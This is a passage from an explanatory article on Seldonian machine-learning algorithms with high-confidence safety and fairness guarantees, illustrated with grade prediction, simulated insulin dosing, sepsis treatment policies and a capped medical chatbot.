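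The quasi-Seldonian versions returned a solution in all 43,303 runs. These were leave-one-out tests, in which each run trained on all students except one and then predicted that student's grade. Any two training sets were therefore almost identical, so the experiment was close to a single run. It shows that the algorithm can find an acceptable line in a real data set of this size, but not how often it would return an unsafe line on fresh data sets, which is what δ limits.

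The same problem affects the comparison with the ordinary penalty method. At λ = 1, that method's gap was 0.04, inside the limit, but Thomas and colleagues conclude from the error bars that it would exceed 0.05 more than 5% of the time. The error bars show how precisely they measured the gap of what was nearly a single line. That gives reason to doubt that the true gap is below 0.05, but it doesn't show how often training would produce a line that breaks the limit.

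### A penalty inside the search

With plenty of data, the plain quasi-Seldonian version tends towards a line with a gap just under 0.05, because accuracy is best there. But 0.05 is only the largest gap the user will accept, and most users would like a smaller one if it costs little accuracy. The second version therefore changes what candidate selection minimises. Among the lines that it predicts will pass the safety test, it looks for the lowest value of

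MSE + λ × (size of the gap)

This brings back the penalty weight λ, which is hard to choose. In the ordinary penalty method, λ has to keep the gap within the limit, and λ = 0.1 gave a gap of 0.26, far above it. The quasi-Seldonian version makes the limit a separate requirement, so the same λ gave a gap of 0.03. If λ is too low, the search ends up near the limit, as it would with no penalty, and if λ is too high, the predictions are less accurate than they need to be. The safety test doesn't depend on λ, so a bad choice doesn't make an unsafe result any more likely than δ allows. A high λ may help a candidate pass, because it moves the candidate away from the limit, as a larger inflation factor would.

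A discrepancy in the 2019 supplement shows how this arrangement tolerates mistakes. The text describes a penalty on the size of the *average* difference between women's and men's errors, but the pseudocode penalises the average size of the *individual* differences between paired students, which stays large even when the two groups have the same average error. A programmer who copied the pseudocode might get a worse line, but the guarantee would still hold.

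### Five definitions of fairness

Thomas and colleagues then changed the task to classifying whether a student's grade average would be at least 3.0. The primary objective was accuracy. They ran the experiment with five definitions of fairness from the research literature, one at a time, and chose the limits for illustration.

| Definition | What it compares between women and men | Limit |
|---|---|---|
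| Disparate impact | Share of students predicted to reach 3.0 | The smaller share must be at least 80% of the larger |
| Demographic parity | Share of students predicted to reach 3.0 | Difference of at most 0.15 |
| Equal opportunity | False negative rate: how often the classifier fails students who do reach 3.0 | Difference of at most 0.20 |
| Predictive equality | False positive rate: how often it passes students who don't reach 3.0 | Difference of at most 0.20 |
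| Equalised odds | Both error rates | Tolerance of 0.35 |

This experiment does measure how often the algorithms fail. Thomas and colleagues ran 250 trials for each training set size. In each trial, they drew a training set at random from the records, then a larger set from the remaining students to check the result. They recorded the accuracy, the solution rate (how often the algorithm returned a classifier at all) and the failure rate (how often it returned one that broke the constraint). With 250 trials, an observed failure rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%.

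### Bounding a ratio or a difference

In the regression task, the t formula applies directly to the error differences between paired women and men. This doesn't work for disparate impact, a ratio of two rates, because a ratio calculated from a sample does not, on average, equal the true ratio. Thomas and colleagues therefore compute a confidence interval for each rate and combine the intervals.

Suppose the safety data contain 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and the classifier predicts that 60% of the women and 50% of the men will reach 3.0. The algorithm divides δ = 0.05 equally between the two rates, so each end of an interval may be wrong 2.5% of the time. The t formula gives intervals of 57.0% to 63.0% for the women and 46.9% to 53.1% for the men.

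In the worst case, the women's rate is at the top of its interval and the men's is at the bottom. The difference would then be 16.1 percentage points, over the limit of 15, so the classifier fails the demographic parity test although the measured difference is only 10. It also fails the disparate impact test, because the worst-case ratio is 46.9/63.0, or 74%, although the measured ratio is 83%. With the same rates, the classifier would need about 7,600 students of each gender to pass the disparate impact test.

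If the women's true rate is higher than the men's, these bounds are wrong only if the women's rate is above its interval or the men's rate is below its interval. Each has a probability of at most 2.5%, so by Boole's inequality the bounds are wrong at most 5% of the time.

Similar rules cover most formulas a user might write. To add two quantities, the algorithm adds the lower ends and the upper ends of their intervals. To multiply them, it takes the smallest and largest of the four products of the ends. For an absolute value, the upper bound is the distance from zero to the further end. Division works only if the denominator's interval excludes zero; otherwise there is no finite bound, and the candidate can't pass. A user can therefore enter a new definition of fairness without deriving a new statistical test.

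This flexibility requires more data. The combined bound assumes that both rates are at their worst at once, which is unlikely. In the example, it adds 6.1 points to the measured difference. A single t interval on 1,000 woman–man pairs would add only 3.6, and the classifier would then pass the demographic parity test. The combined test is also stricter than the user asked for, since a classifier exactly at the limit would pass it about 0.3% of the time, while δ allows 5%.

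More complicated fairness definitions widen the intervals further. Equalised odds involves four rates, so each gets a smaller share of δ and a wider interval. False negative rates can be measured only on students who reached 3.0, which leaves fewer cases for each interval. Thomas and colleagues suggest that the algorithm could use some of its data to decide which parts of a definition need a two-sided interval and which need only a one-sided one.

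### Where the other methods failed

Thomas and colleagues tested a Seldonian classifier that uses Hoeffding's inequality and a quasi-Seldonian one that uses the t formula. Both had failure rates below 5% for all five definitions of fairness at every data size. Standard classifiers such as logistic regression, which ignore fairness, were usually unfair at every data size. None of the classifiers used gender to make predictions, so withholding it was not enough to make the standard ones fair.

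Two of the methods compared were designed for fairness. Fairlearn lets the user set a tolerance for differences in quantities such as error rates, and looks for an accurate classifier within that tolerance. Fairness Constraints limits the covariance between gender and the classifier's predictions, which is easier to optimise than the disparate impact ratio. Both methods enforce their limits on the training data and always return a classifier, without testing it on held-out data. Each method produced unfair classifiers for at least one definition of fairness.

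The failures were common with small training sets, where a classifier can look fair by chance. With 50 women and 50 men, and rates near 50%, the measured difference between the two rates has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so a classifier with a true difference of 15 points could easily have a measured difference of 5. A user of Fairlearn could set a stricter tolerance to allow for such errors, but would have to work out how much stricter to make it for a given sample, whereas a confidence interval widens automatically when there are fewer data.

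Thomas and colleagues write in the main text of their 2019 paper that the Seldonian methods achieved their low failure rates "without significant losses to accuracy", but they report in the supplement that accuracy and solution rates were low in some cases. With enough data, both methods consistently returned fair classifiers about as accurate as the best alternatives, many of which were unfair. Thomas and colleagues call the two methods preliminary and expect that better candidate selection would help them pass the safety test more often with less data. They also suggest tighter bounds, such as the empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the measured variance instead of relying only on the range.

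### Was the comparison fair?

An obvious objection to the experiment is that it mostly tested Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints against definitions of fairness they weren't designed to enforce. Only three of the ten pairings of method and definition match a method with its purpose. Fairness Constraints targets disparate impact, and the Fairlearn code that Thomas and colleagues used can enforce demographic parity and equalised odds. They acknowledge the mismatch and say they included the other pairings to show when a method happens to limit a kind of unfairness it wasn't designed to address.

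For the three definitions that the Fairlearn code didn't cover, they had it enforce equalised odds instead, with tolerances of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Equalised odds is a sensible substitute for equal opportunity and predictive equality, because it requires both, but it is a poor substitute for disparate impact. If a larger share of women than men reach 3.0, even a perfect classifier, with error rates of zero for both groups, will predict success for a larger share of women. A tolerance of 1 imposes no constraint, because two rates can't differ by more than 1, so failures at that setting aren't evidence about how well Fairlearn enforces fairness.

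But the objection doesn't apply to the matched pairings, and the supplement reports failures there too. On small data sets, Fairness Constraints often returned classifiers that were unfair under disparate impact, and Fairlearn often returned ones that were unfair under demographic parity. The experiment is good evidence that enforcing a fairness limit on the training data isn't enough when data are scarce. It is weaker evidence that only the Seldonian methods can reliably enforce all five definitions, because nobody had adapted the other two methods to all five.

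Another imbalance favours the Seldonian methods even in the matched pairings, because only they could answer No Solution Found. A low failure rate on a small data set is therefore impressive only if the solution rate is reasonably high. A more informative experiment would have given Fairlearn's classifiers the same held-out test and compared how often they passed and how accurate they were. Fairlearn would then be the candidate selection step of a Seldonian algorithm, and Thomas and colleagues propose using it as a component of one.

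### RobinHood and decisions with missing outcomes

In grade prediction, the records show every student's actual grade, whatever the classifier would have predicted. For many other decisions, the records show only the action taken in each case and its outcome. A bank that turns down an applicant, for example, never finds out whether that person would have repaid the loan. RobinHood, an algorithm that Metevier and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns from records of this kind. Researchers call the problem an offline contextual bandit. The solution is a policy that chooses an action for each new case, and the primary objective is the average reward, such as the number of loans repaid.

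RobinHood estimates how a new policy would have performed by reweighting the old outcomes. If the old policy approved an applicant with probability 0.5 and the new one would approve them with probability 0.9, the outcome of that loan counts 1.8 times. A fairness constraint can be any formula built from quantities that the user can estimate without bias, and RobinHood combines the confidence intervals for those quantities using the rules described above.

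Candidate selection has to predict the result of this combined test. It uses the candidate data to compute an interval for each part, based on the number of measurements expected in the safety data, and doubles the interval's width. It then combines the widened intervals into a predicted upper bound for each constraint and, like the tutorial's search, uses a barrier function to find policies that should pass.

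Doubling the interval gives a candidate a better chance of passing the safety test here than in the tutorial problem, because the combined interval is already wider than needed to account for the noise. RobinHood's experiments used 40% of the training data for candidate selection and 60% for the safety test. For that split, the approximation from the tutorial problem gives a 96% chance of passing a test on the difference between two rates, assuming δ = 0.05, no selection optimism and similar uncertainty in both rates. With a direct t interval on the difference, the chance would be 85%.

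Unlike the tutorial's algorithm, RobinHood has a proof of consistency under some technical conditions. The proof relies on the search accepting a policy only if its predicted bound is below zero by at least a small fixed margin, ξ. As the data grow, the confidence intervals shrink towards zero but ξ stays the same, so chance errors eventually become too small to make the candidate fail the safety test. However, the margin always keeps the policy a little further inside the limit than necessary, however much data there is. The proof also needs at least one policy that satisfies the constraint by more than ξ.

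In *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (NeurIPS 2019), Metevier and colleagues tested RobinHood on a tutoring system, loan approvals and criminal recidivism, and concluded that it could return fair solutions with high probability. In the paper's published reviews, one reviewer objected to the word "fair" because the method makes a model satisfy chosen statistical properties, and fairness metrics are just examples of these. The objection applies equally to the grade experiments, where a classifier that satisfies demographic parity may still have very different error rates for women and men. The safety test will not detect this difference unless the user has specified a constraint on error rates.

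### Larger models and later uses

RobinHood uses black-box search, as the grade classifiers did. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025), a paper on unequal rewards between groups, points out that this makes RobinHood hard to use on large data sets with many variables. The safety test doesn't have this problem because it only measures one finished candidate.

*Conformal Policy Control* raises a different limitation, which is that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but can't regulate a model that someone else trained. A user could submit such a model to the safety test as the candidate, and the guarantee would hold. But the test can only accept or reject the model, not adjust its behaviour until it passes.

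In other cases, the designer doesn't yet know what the model will be used for. Many organisations train a model that turns raw data into a compact numerical representation, which other people then use for their own predictions. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the Seldonian design to this situation. The constraint is that no classifier built on the representation, for any task, may have a demographic parity gap above a limit the user chooses.

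They cannot test every possible classifier, so they look for the one with the largest demographic parity gap. After candidate selection proposes a representation, they train an adversary, a second model that predicts each person's group from it. For two groups and yes-or-no predictions, they prove that the gap equals the absolute covariance between prediction and group, divided by the variance of the group variable. The classifier with the largest gap is therefore the one whose predictions covary most strongly with group membership, which is what the adversary is trained to achieve. The safety test then measures the adversary's gap on held-out data and computes a t bound. As in the earlier algorithms, candidate selection anticipates this test and widens the interval to allow for overfitting.

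Luo and colleagues compared their method with six others on three real data sets, each with two or three prediction tasks. Their method kept unfairness within the limit as often as required. Each of the others either broke the limit in at least 10% of trials or gave less accurate predictions.

Their guarantee assumes the best possible adversary, but in practice the adversary is only the best that training could find. This is a more serious weakness than a badly chosen λ in the grade experiment, because λ affects only the search, while the adversary is part of the safety test. If the adversary misses a pattern that reveals people's group, the measured gap will be too small, and an unfair representation can pass however large the held-out sample is.

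## Adjusting insulin doses from a short list of candidates

The algorithms for predicting grades search a large space for one candidate, then test it on data kept out of the search. If a designer can list a few candidates before seeing any data, the algorithm can skip the search and test every candidate on all the data. In their 2019 paper, Thomas and colleagues used this approach to adjust insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes.

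### The dosing problem

People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin, the hormone that moves sugar from the blood into muscle and liver, so many of them inject it before meals. If the dose is too small, blood sugar stays high, which harms their health in the long term. If it is too large, blood sugar falls too low, which can cause confusion, coma or even death. A simple formula gives the dose:

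dose = (carbohydrates in the meal) / CR + (blood sugar − target) / CF

CR is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin should cover, and CF is how far one unit should lower blood sugar, in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Suppose someone with a blood sugar of 158 and a target of 108 is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate. The dose is 10 units with CR = 10 and CF = 12.5, and about 12 units with CR = 8.5 and CF = 10. For the simulated patient, the first pair of settings is nearly ideal, while the second often causes low blood sugar.

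A doctor can't know the best settings for a new patient, so the experiment starts from a plausible range, with CR between 8.5 and 11 and CF between 10 and 15. Each day the dose calculator uses a random pair of settings from this range, and the simulator generates the patient's blood sugar for every minute. Each day's settings and results form one record. The random draws are necessary because records from a single pair would contain no information about any other pair.

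A solution here is a smaller range from which the calculator will draw its settings in future. Thomas and colleagues used 27 candidates, each covering a quarter of the doctor's range. The primary objective penalises each minute by the squared distance of blood sugar from the target, with low blood sugar penalised twice as heavily as high. The behavioural constraint, with δ = 0.05, requires that the average penalty for blood sugar below the target be no higher under the new range than under the doctor's.

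### Estimating a new policy from old days

To test a grade classifier, the algorithm can run it on old records and compare its predictions with the actual grades. According to UMass Amherst, this doesn't work for a policy, because different decisions would have produced different data. For example, a larger insulin dose at breakfast changes the patient's blood sugar for hours.

Importance sampling gets around this by reweighting the days that did happen, as RobinHood does with loans:

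1. For each recorded day, divide the probability that the new policy would choose that day's settings by the probability that the old policy chose them. This is the day's weight. (For continuous settings, probability densities take the place of probabilities.)
2. Multiply the day's score by its weight.
3. Average the results over all recorded days.

The estimate is right on average because the old probabilities cancel:

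Σ old(x) · [new(x) / old(x)] · score(x) = Σ new(x) · score(x)

The left side is the expected average of the weighted scores under the old policy, and the right side is the new policy's true average score. The old policy must have had some chance of choosing every setting that the new one might choose.

Each of the 27 candidates covers a quarter of the doctor's range, so days inside a candidate's range get a weight of 4 and all others get 0. Of 40 recorded days, about 10 should fall inside. If 13 do, the estimate is 13 × 4 / 40 = 1.3 times the average score of those days. Since all scores are negative, the candidate's estimate is 30% worse than its average score on those days. If no days fall inside, its estimate is 0, which is the best possible score.

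Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Importance Sampling with Unequal Support*, removed this error by using the known probability that a day falls inside the range. For each of the 27 candidates, their method averages the scores of the days inside that candidate's range. They tested it on the same simulated patient with 30 days of data. For the narrowest ranges, the variance of the ordinary estimate approached 0.06, a standard deviation of about 0.24, although the best and worst settings differed by only about 0.06. The new method's estimates varied far less. The insulin algorithm uses this method and rejects any candidate with no days inside its range.

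Thomas and colleagues reduced the noise further with a model of a similar patient. The algorithm uses the model to predict scores and the real records to correct the predictions. Choosing settings with the model alone would have been dangerous, because the ones it rated highest caused frequent low blood sugar. With the correction, the model's errors cancel out on average, so it can make the estimates more precise without biasing them.

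### Twenty-seven tests on the same days

Because the risk adds up when several candidates are tested, the algorithm divides δ among the 27 tests. Suppose there are k candidates, all chosen before the data arrive, and each upper bound Uᵢ has a probability of at most δ/k of falling below the true g(θᵢ). By Boole's inequality,

Pr(at least one bound is too low) ≤ k · (δ/k) = δ

If no bound is too low, every candidate that passes is safe. The algorithm can then return the one with the best estimated score, even though it estimates the scores from the same days. This method is called a union bound. In the insulin problem, the algorithm also has to estimate how much low blood sugar the doctor's range causes, so it divides δ into 28 parts of about 0.18% each.

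Splitting the data equally leaves half as many measurements for the safety test, which makes the interval √2, or about 1.41, times as wide. The table compares this split with a union bound, using normal quantiles. The last column shows how far inside the limit a candidate must be to pass 90% of the time, in standard errors of an average over all the data.

| Design, with δ = 0.05 | Relative width of the interval | Distance for a 90% chance of passing |
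|---|---|---|
| 1 candidate, all the data | 1.00 | 2.9 |
| 2 candidates, all the data | 1.19 | 3.2 |
| 5 candidates, all the data | 1.41 | 3.6 |
| 27 candidates, all the data | 1.76 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 candidates, all the data | 2.37 | 5.2 |
| 1 candidate, half the data | 1.41 | 4.1 |

Splitting the data gives a tighter confidence bound than the union bound once the list has more than five candidates. But an average over half the data is also noisier, so the candidate needs a larger safety margin to pass reliably. For a 90% chance of passing, the two designs perform equally well at about 23 candidates and nearly equally at 27. The split design also depends on picking the right candidate from the other half of the data, while the union bound allows every candidate to be tested. Testing all 27 is therefore probably the better choice.

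Thomas and colleagues leave open when each design is better in general. The interval widens slowly as the list grows, so a list of even 1,000 candidates is workable with enough data. The harder requirement is putting a good candidate on the list in advance, which is easy for two dosing parameters and hopeless for a neural network.

### Revising a failed candidate

The same reasoning applies when a candidate fails its safety test and the designer revises it and tests it again on the same safety data. If the designer learns only that the candidate failed, there is only one revision they would propose, so the procedure amounts to testing a list of two candidates. With k attempts, each tested at level δ, the chance of returning an unsafe solution can reach kδ.

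To restore the guarantee, the designer can set a maximum of k attempts in advance and run each test at δ/k. With no fixed maximum, they can test at δ/2, then δ/4, then δ/8, and so on, because these never add up to more than δ. Both corrections require that the designer learns only whether each candidate passed. A designer who sees the measured value of g could revise the candidate differently for each possible value, so the list of solutions that might be tested is much longer than the number of attempts.

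Using fresh safety data for each attempt prevents this leak of information, but the overall risk still grows with the number of attempts. Thomas and colleagues note that if each run has up to a δ chance of returning an unsafe solution, the chance of getting at least one from k runs can be up to kδ.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) showed how much damage retesting can do in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*. Four of the six authors worked at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which was considering how to let companies update medical software after approval. They simulated a developer who tested 50 changes to a model on the same 100 cases, with a 10% error limit for each test. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer learned only whether each change passed, and made further changes in any direction that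 did. In 75% of runs, at least one harmful change passed. By the end, the model appeared to have improved on the tests, but on average it had become worse.

This developer kept making changes after a pass, so each new change could depend on the whole history of passes and failures. That makes 2ᵀ − 1 possible models for T tests, or 32,767 for 15 tests. Dividing the error limit among all of them is valid but very strict. In a second simulation, where the developer retrained a model on new data and most changes were improvements, an average of two out of 15 possible changes passed under this correction.

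Feng and colleagues raised that number to 4.5 by passing the error share of each approved change on to later tests. If the change was acceptable, its share is still unused, and if it was harmful, the error has already happened. They raised the average to 5.5 by taking account of the similarity between successive models and having the developer describe an update plan in advance. A designer whose candidates keep failing has no shares to pass on, because only a pass frees one, but could still benefit from the similarity between candidates. The text-message algorithm discussed later uses a different method to reuse data, adding random noise.

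### Two hundred simulated treatments

Thomas and colleagues compared their algorithm with a standard one that used the same estimates and 27 candidates but ignored the constraint and always returned the candidate with the best estimated score. They ran 200 trials for each amount of data, from five days to a year.

With little data, the standard algorithm often made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar heavily. It needed about 75 days of data to reduce such failures to about 5% of trials. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm did not make low blood sugar more common in any trial, though its true failure rate could still be up to about 1.5% at each data size. It first returned a change with about a month of data, did so frequently from about 75 days, and did so in every trial with about 180 days.

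Thomas and colleagues conclude that the guarantee had little downside, because their algorithm began to return changes frequently around when the standard one became safe. However, a user of the standard algorithm would have no way of knowing when it had become safe.

The test is much stricter than δ suggests, which helps explain the absence of failures. Like the fairness tests, it combines two separate intervals, so the measured improvement has to exceed the sum of both. If daily scores vary equally in both ranges, that sum is about five standard errors. With normally distributed errors, a candidate no better than the doctor's range would pass less than once in a million tests.

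Real failures can be more common than that. When Thomas and colleagues left out the model of the similar patient, the algorithm returned harmful ranges in some trials, though well under 5% of them. This is probably because very bad days are uncommon. If a candidate's few recorded days include none, its average is good and its t interval is narrow, like those of the chatbot with no harmful answers in its sample.

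The objective and the constraint conflict little in this version of the problem. The doctor's range included settings that gave too much insulin, so reducing low blood sugar also improved the overall score. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm improved the objective every time it made a change, although the constraint didn't require it to. The standard algorithm failed because it had too little data, and more data fixed this.

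Thomas and colleagues repeated the experiment with all ten adults in the simulator and with other constraints, using 32 trials each, and failures stayed well below 5%. The algorithm needed more data when the constraint counted only the time spent at or below 70 mg/dL, because most minutes then score zero and each day provides less information.

The Seldonian Toolkit's *Example*, a later tutorial, splits the data equally and searches a continuous space of ranges instead of using a list. At first the search could choose the size of the range, and it shrank the range until only a few days of data fell inside, an extreme case of selection optimism. Penalising small ranges didn't fully fix this, so the tutorial fixed the size at a third of the doctor's range. The algorithm then sometimes returned a solution with about 15 days of data, but it needed about 1,000 days to return one every time. It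 never broke the constraint in the 100 trials run at each data size. The tutorial used a different patient, simulator and scoring formula, so the gap between 180 and 1,000 days is only weak evidence in favour of the list.

### When every improvement breaks the constraint

Thomas and colleagues then changed the constraint so that the time spent with *high* blood sugar, at or above 180 mg/dL, must not increase. The patient, the objective and the 27 candidates stayed the same. Every candidate now either increased that time or lowered the score on the primary objective. The algorithm returned No Solution Found in all 32 trials.

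Even with a full year of data, the standard algorithm still increased high blood sugar. In its objective, the benefit of reducing low blood sugar outweighs the penalty for the extra high blood sugar, so better estimates made the algorithm more likely to choose a candidate that broke the constraint.

Thomas and colleagues call the refusals ideal behaviour, but their published algorithm checks only the constraint. It doesn't require a new range to improve the objective, so it could have returned a candidate that reduced high blood sugar but made the treatment worse overall. Any such candidates probably failed the safety test for lack of evidence. According to the supplement, the patient had high blood sugar only 0.058% of the time under the doctor's range, less than a minute a day, so a reduction would be very hard to prove. To rule out candidates that make the treatment worse overall, a user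 can add a second constraint that the objective must not fall.

Whether the two goals conflict also depends on the starting point. When the doctor's range was much worse, with CR between 20 and 30 and CF between 5 and 10, the algorithm found changes that reduced both high and low blood sugar.

### What a refusal leaves in place

After a refusal, the patient stays on the doctor's range. This satisfies the constraint by definition, since the constraint only requires the new range to be no worse than the doctor's, but it doesn't show that the doctor's range is good. Under that range, the patient was at or below 70 mg/dL about 1% of the time. If the constraint had set an absolute limit of 0.5%, every refusal would have left the patient on a treatment known to exceed the limit, and counting No Solution Found as safe would have been a convention unrelated to the patient's health.

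Refusing is the right outcome when the existing treatment is acceptable and the evidence for a change is weak, or when no change can satisfy the constraint. It doesn't help someone who has no existing treatment and needs a dose before the next meal. For cases with too little data, Thomas and colleagues mention a weaker standard, which lets an algorithm return a solution unless the same data can show with high confidence that it is unsafe. They say that such methods don't provide satisfying guarantees. With five days of records, almost any dose would pass, because so little data could rarely show that a dose is unsafe.

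The algorithm also doesn't report why it refused a change. A doctor should wait for more data if there was too little, but waiting is pointless if the constraint rules out every improvement. Thomas and colleagues could tell which was the case only because they could simulate each candidate for as long as they liked. Both they and UMass Amherst list explaining a refusal as an open problem. A partial solution would be to also compute a *lower* confidence bound on g. If that bound is above zero, the data show that the candidate is unsafe, and more data are unlikely to change that result.

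### The limits of a simulated patient

Thomas and colleagues used a simulator that the FDA has accepted as a substitute for animal trials, but that acceptance falls far short of showing that a treatment is safe for people. They present the experiment as a proof of concept and list what a clinical version would need to account for, including physical activity, insulin still active from earlier injections, and the delay before a sensor registers a change.

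The statistics also depend on the simulation, because the t bound treats the days as independent samples from a patient who never changes. Over 180 days, a real person may fall ill, lose weight or start exercising. However, only a simulator can show how often the algorithm fails for one individual, because this requires repeating the same 180 days 200 times.

Simulators can also model the body inaccurately. The Seldonian Toolkit tutorial used an open-source approximation in which many of the 30 virtual patients reached physically impossible blood sugar levels within hours under any reasonable settings. The tutorial therefore used a patient whose blood sugar was more stable.

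Real patients may also ignore the advice. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulator in which the algorithm only recommends insulin and meals, and the outcome depends partly on whether the patient complies. Importance sampling can account for this if the records contain the recommended settings and patients follow new recommendations as often as old ones. If a new range makes patients feel worse and they start to skip doses, estimates from the old records will be misleading.

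Mistakes in insulin dosing are dangerous, which makes safety guarantees attractive but also keeps testing on real people difficult. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) tested its controller only on virtual adults for this reason.

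## Staying close to a policy already in use

Each of the 27 insulin candidates was part of the doctor's range, so the algorithm could only recommend settings that the old policy already used. When there are too many policies to list in advance, a designer can get a similar effect by limiting how far the new policy may depart from the old one.

Suppose an old chatbot gives three types of answer to medical questions. A new chatbot, trained to be more helpful, gives the same types in different proportions. Only one type, specific advice, can be harmful, and it is harmful a quarter of the time.

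| Type of answer | Old chatbot | New chatbot | Ratio of new to old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refers the user to a doctor | 60% | 10% | 0.17 |
| General advice | 30% | 20% | 0.67 |
| Specific advice | 10% | 70% | 7 |

The old chatbot gives harmful answers 2.5% of the time and the new one 17.5%, while the limit is 10%. If no answer becomes more than four times as likely as it was with the old chatbot, the harmful share can't exceed 4 × 2.5% = 10%. The designer doesn't need to know which answers are harmful, but the limit is only guaranteed if users keep asking the same kinds of question.

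Staying close to the old policy also makes the old records more useful. Importance sampling estimates the new chatbot's harm from old answers by weighting each record by the ratio in the last column. Of 400 old answers, about 40 give specific advice, and those 40 would carry 70% of the weight. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the 400 records then give about as much information as 79 unweighted ones. For a chatbot in between, with shares of 20%, 40% and 40%, the figure is about 182. When a policy makes several decisions in a row, the ratios multiply, so ten decisions that are each twice as likely under the new policy give a weight of 1,024.

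### Moving less where data are thin

Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, learn a policy for several objectives from a fixed batch of records. The sets of actions and states (the situations the policy can face) are both finite. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy should do no worse than the old one on any objective, apart from a small tolerance.

SPIBB stands for safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, an earlier method that changed the policy only for actions that appeared often enough in the records. Satija and colleagues use a softer version. In every state x, the new policy π and the old policy π_b must satisfy

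Σ e(x, a) · |π(a|x) − π_b(a|x)| ≤ ε

where the sum runs over the actions a. The factor e(x, a) bounds the error in what the records show about action a in state x, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of times the action appears there. The user sets ε, the total departure allowed in each state.

For a problem with 100 states, four actions and δ = 0.1, the formula gives an e of about 12.5 divided by the square root of the action's count in a state. If ε = 0.1 and two actions each appear 400 times in a state, the new policy can shift at most 8 percentage points of probability from one to the other, or 2 points if they each appear 25 times.

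The search also builds a model of the environment from the records. In every state, the new policy's choices must be at least as good as the old policy's on each objective, as estimated with this model. The old policy always meets both requirements, so the search always has a policy to return.

The user sets a weight for each objective, and the search picks the policy with the highest weighted sum among those that meet the constraints. Badly chosen weights can produce a less useful policy but don't loosen the constraints, as with the penalty inside the search for grade predictors. Satija and colleagues also explain that the constraint can't simply apply to the weighted sum, because a large gain on one objective could then hide a loss on another.

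Their proof gives a weaker guarantee than it may seem to. With probability at least 1 − δ, no objective gets worse in any state by more than

ε · v_max / (1 − γ)

Here v_max is the largest total reward a policy can expect, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. In the experiments γ was 0.99, so dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the tolerance by 100. With ε = 0.01, the smallest fixed value tested, the bound allows a loss as large as v_max. With the larger values, 0.1 and 1, it allows more than any policy could lose. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the low failure rates in the experiments, and the evidence for them comes from simulation.

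### Grid worlds and sepsis treatment

Satija and colleagues first tested the method on 100 random grids, where an agent had to reach the opposite corner quickly while avoiding pits. A run failed if the new policy took longer than the old one or entered more pits. Maximising the weighted sum without constraints failed often, regardless of the amount of data. Adding only the model-based requirement still failed often when data were scarce, because the model was unreliable. They report that adding the closeness limit as well kept failure rates below δ = 0.1 at every data size from 10 to 2,000 recorded runs, although ε = 1 led to more failures than ε = 0.1.

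They then used the hospital records of 20,954 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The actions were doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. One objective gave +100 if the patient survived and −100 otherwise. The other subtracted 10 each time the policy chose a treatment that appeared fewer than ten times in the training records for patients in the same state. The table shows estimates from held-out records.

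| Objectives that count | Method | Survival score | Penalty for rare treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Survival only | No constraints | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Survival only | Model-based requirement | 91.6 | 15.2 |
| Survival only | Model-based requirement and closeness | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Both equally | No constraints | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| Both equally | Model-based requirement | 86.8 | 2.5 |
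| Both equally | Model-based requirement and closeness | 86.8 | 2.5 |

A score of 97.7 would mean about 99% of patients survived, compared with about 82% under the clinicians. That is hard to believe, and such estimates are least reliable for policies that rely on rare treatments. The policy that maximised survival alone recommended vasopressors in 562 of the 722 states where clinicians usually give none. The policy that used equal weights and stayed close to the clinicians' did so in 93. Satija and colleagues warn that none of these policies is ready for use in intensive care.

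The table also shows a drawback of the closeness limit. When only survival counted, the limit kept the rare-treatment penalty below the clinicians' level but removed nearly all the apparent improvement in survival. Yet the equal-weights policy scored 86.8 on survival and met both constraints. The survival-only search did not find it, probably because the researchers tuned ε separately for each set of weights and needed a tight limit to keep that search away from rare treatments. With equal weights, the closeness limit made no visible difference because the objective already discouraged rare treatments.

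When Satija and colleagues deleted from the records every treatment that appeared fewer than 100 times in a state, the standard method's survival score fell to 11.3. Their own method, which penalised those treatments instead of deleting them, scored 86.8.

### Letting the data set the distance

A user of this method knows how much harm is acceptable but has to find a suitable ε by trial and error. *Conformal Policy Control* instead takes the acceptable harm as an input and uses data from the old policy to calculate the permitted distance. It needs a safe policy π₀, whose average loss is at most the user's limit α, and an optimised policy π₁, trained by anyone using any method. The loss can be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one.

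It combines the two into a capped policy:

π_β(a|x) is proportional to min( π₁(a|x), β · π₀(a|x) )

A very small β gives the safe policy, and a large one gives the optimised policy. For the chatbots, β = 2 leaves the first two types of answer at 10% and 20% and cuts specific advice from 70% to 20%. These shares add up to 50%, so rescaling them gives 20%, 40% and 40%. Specific advice is now four times as common as under the old chatbot, so the largest ratio after rescaling can exceed β.

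The capped chatbot needs no retraining. The system draws an answer from the new chatbot and accepts it with probability

min( 1, β · π₀(a|x) / π₁(a|x) )

If the sampler rejects an answer, it draws another. At β = 2, it keeps all referrals and general advice but only 29% of specific advice, so it needs two draws per answer on average.

To choose β, the algorithm uses records that had no part in training. It starts with a small β and weights each record i by wᵢ, the ratio of its probability under the capped policy to its probability under the policy that produced it. It then adds one imaginary record with the largest weight any action could have, w_max, and the worst possible loss, B. The cap passes if

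(Σ wᵢ · lossᵢ + w_max · B) / (Σ wᵢ + w_max) ≤ α

The algorithm keeps raising β until this average exceeds α, and returns the last value that passed. If no value passes, the safe policy stays in use.

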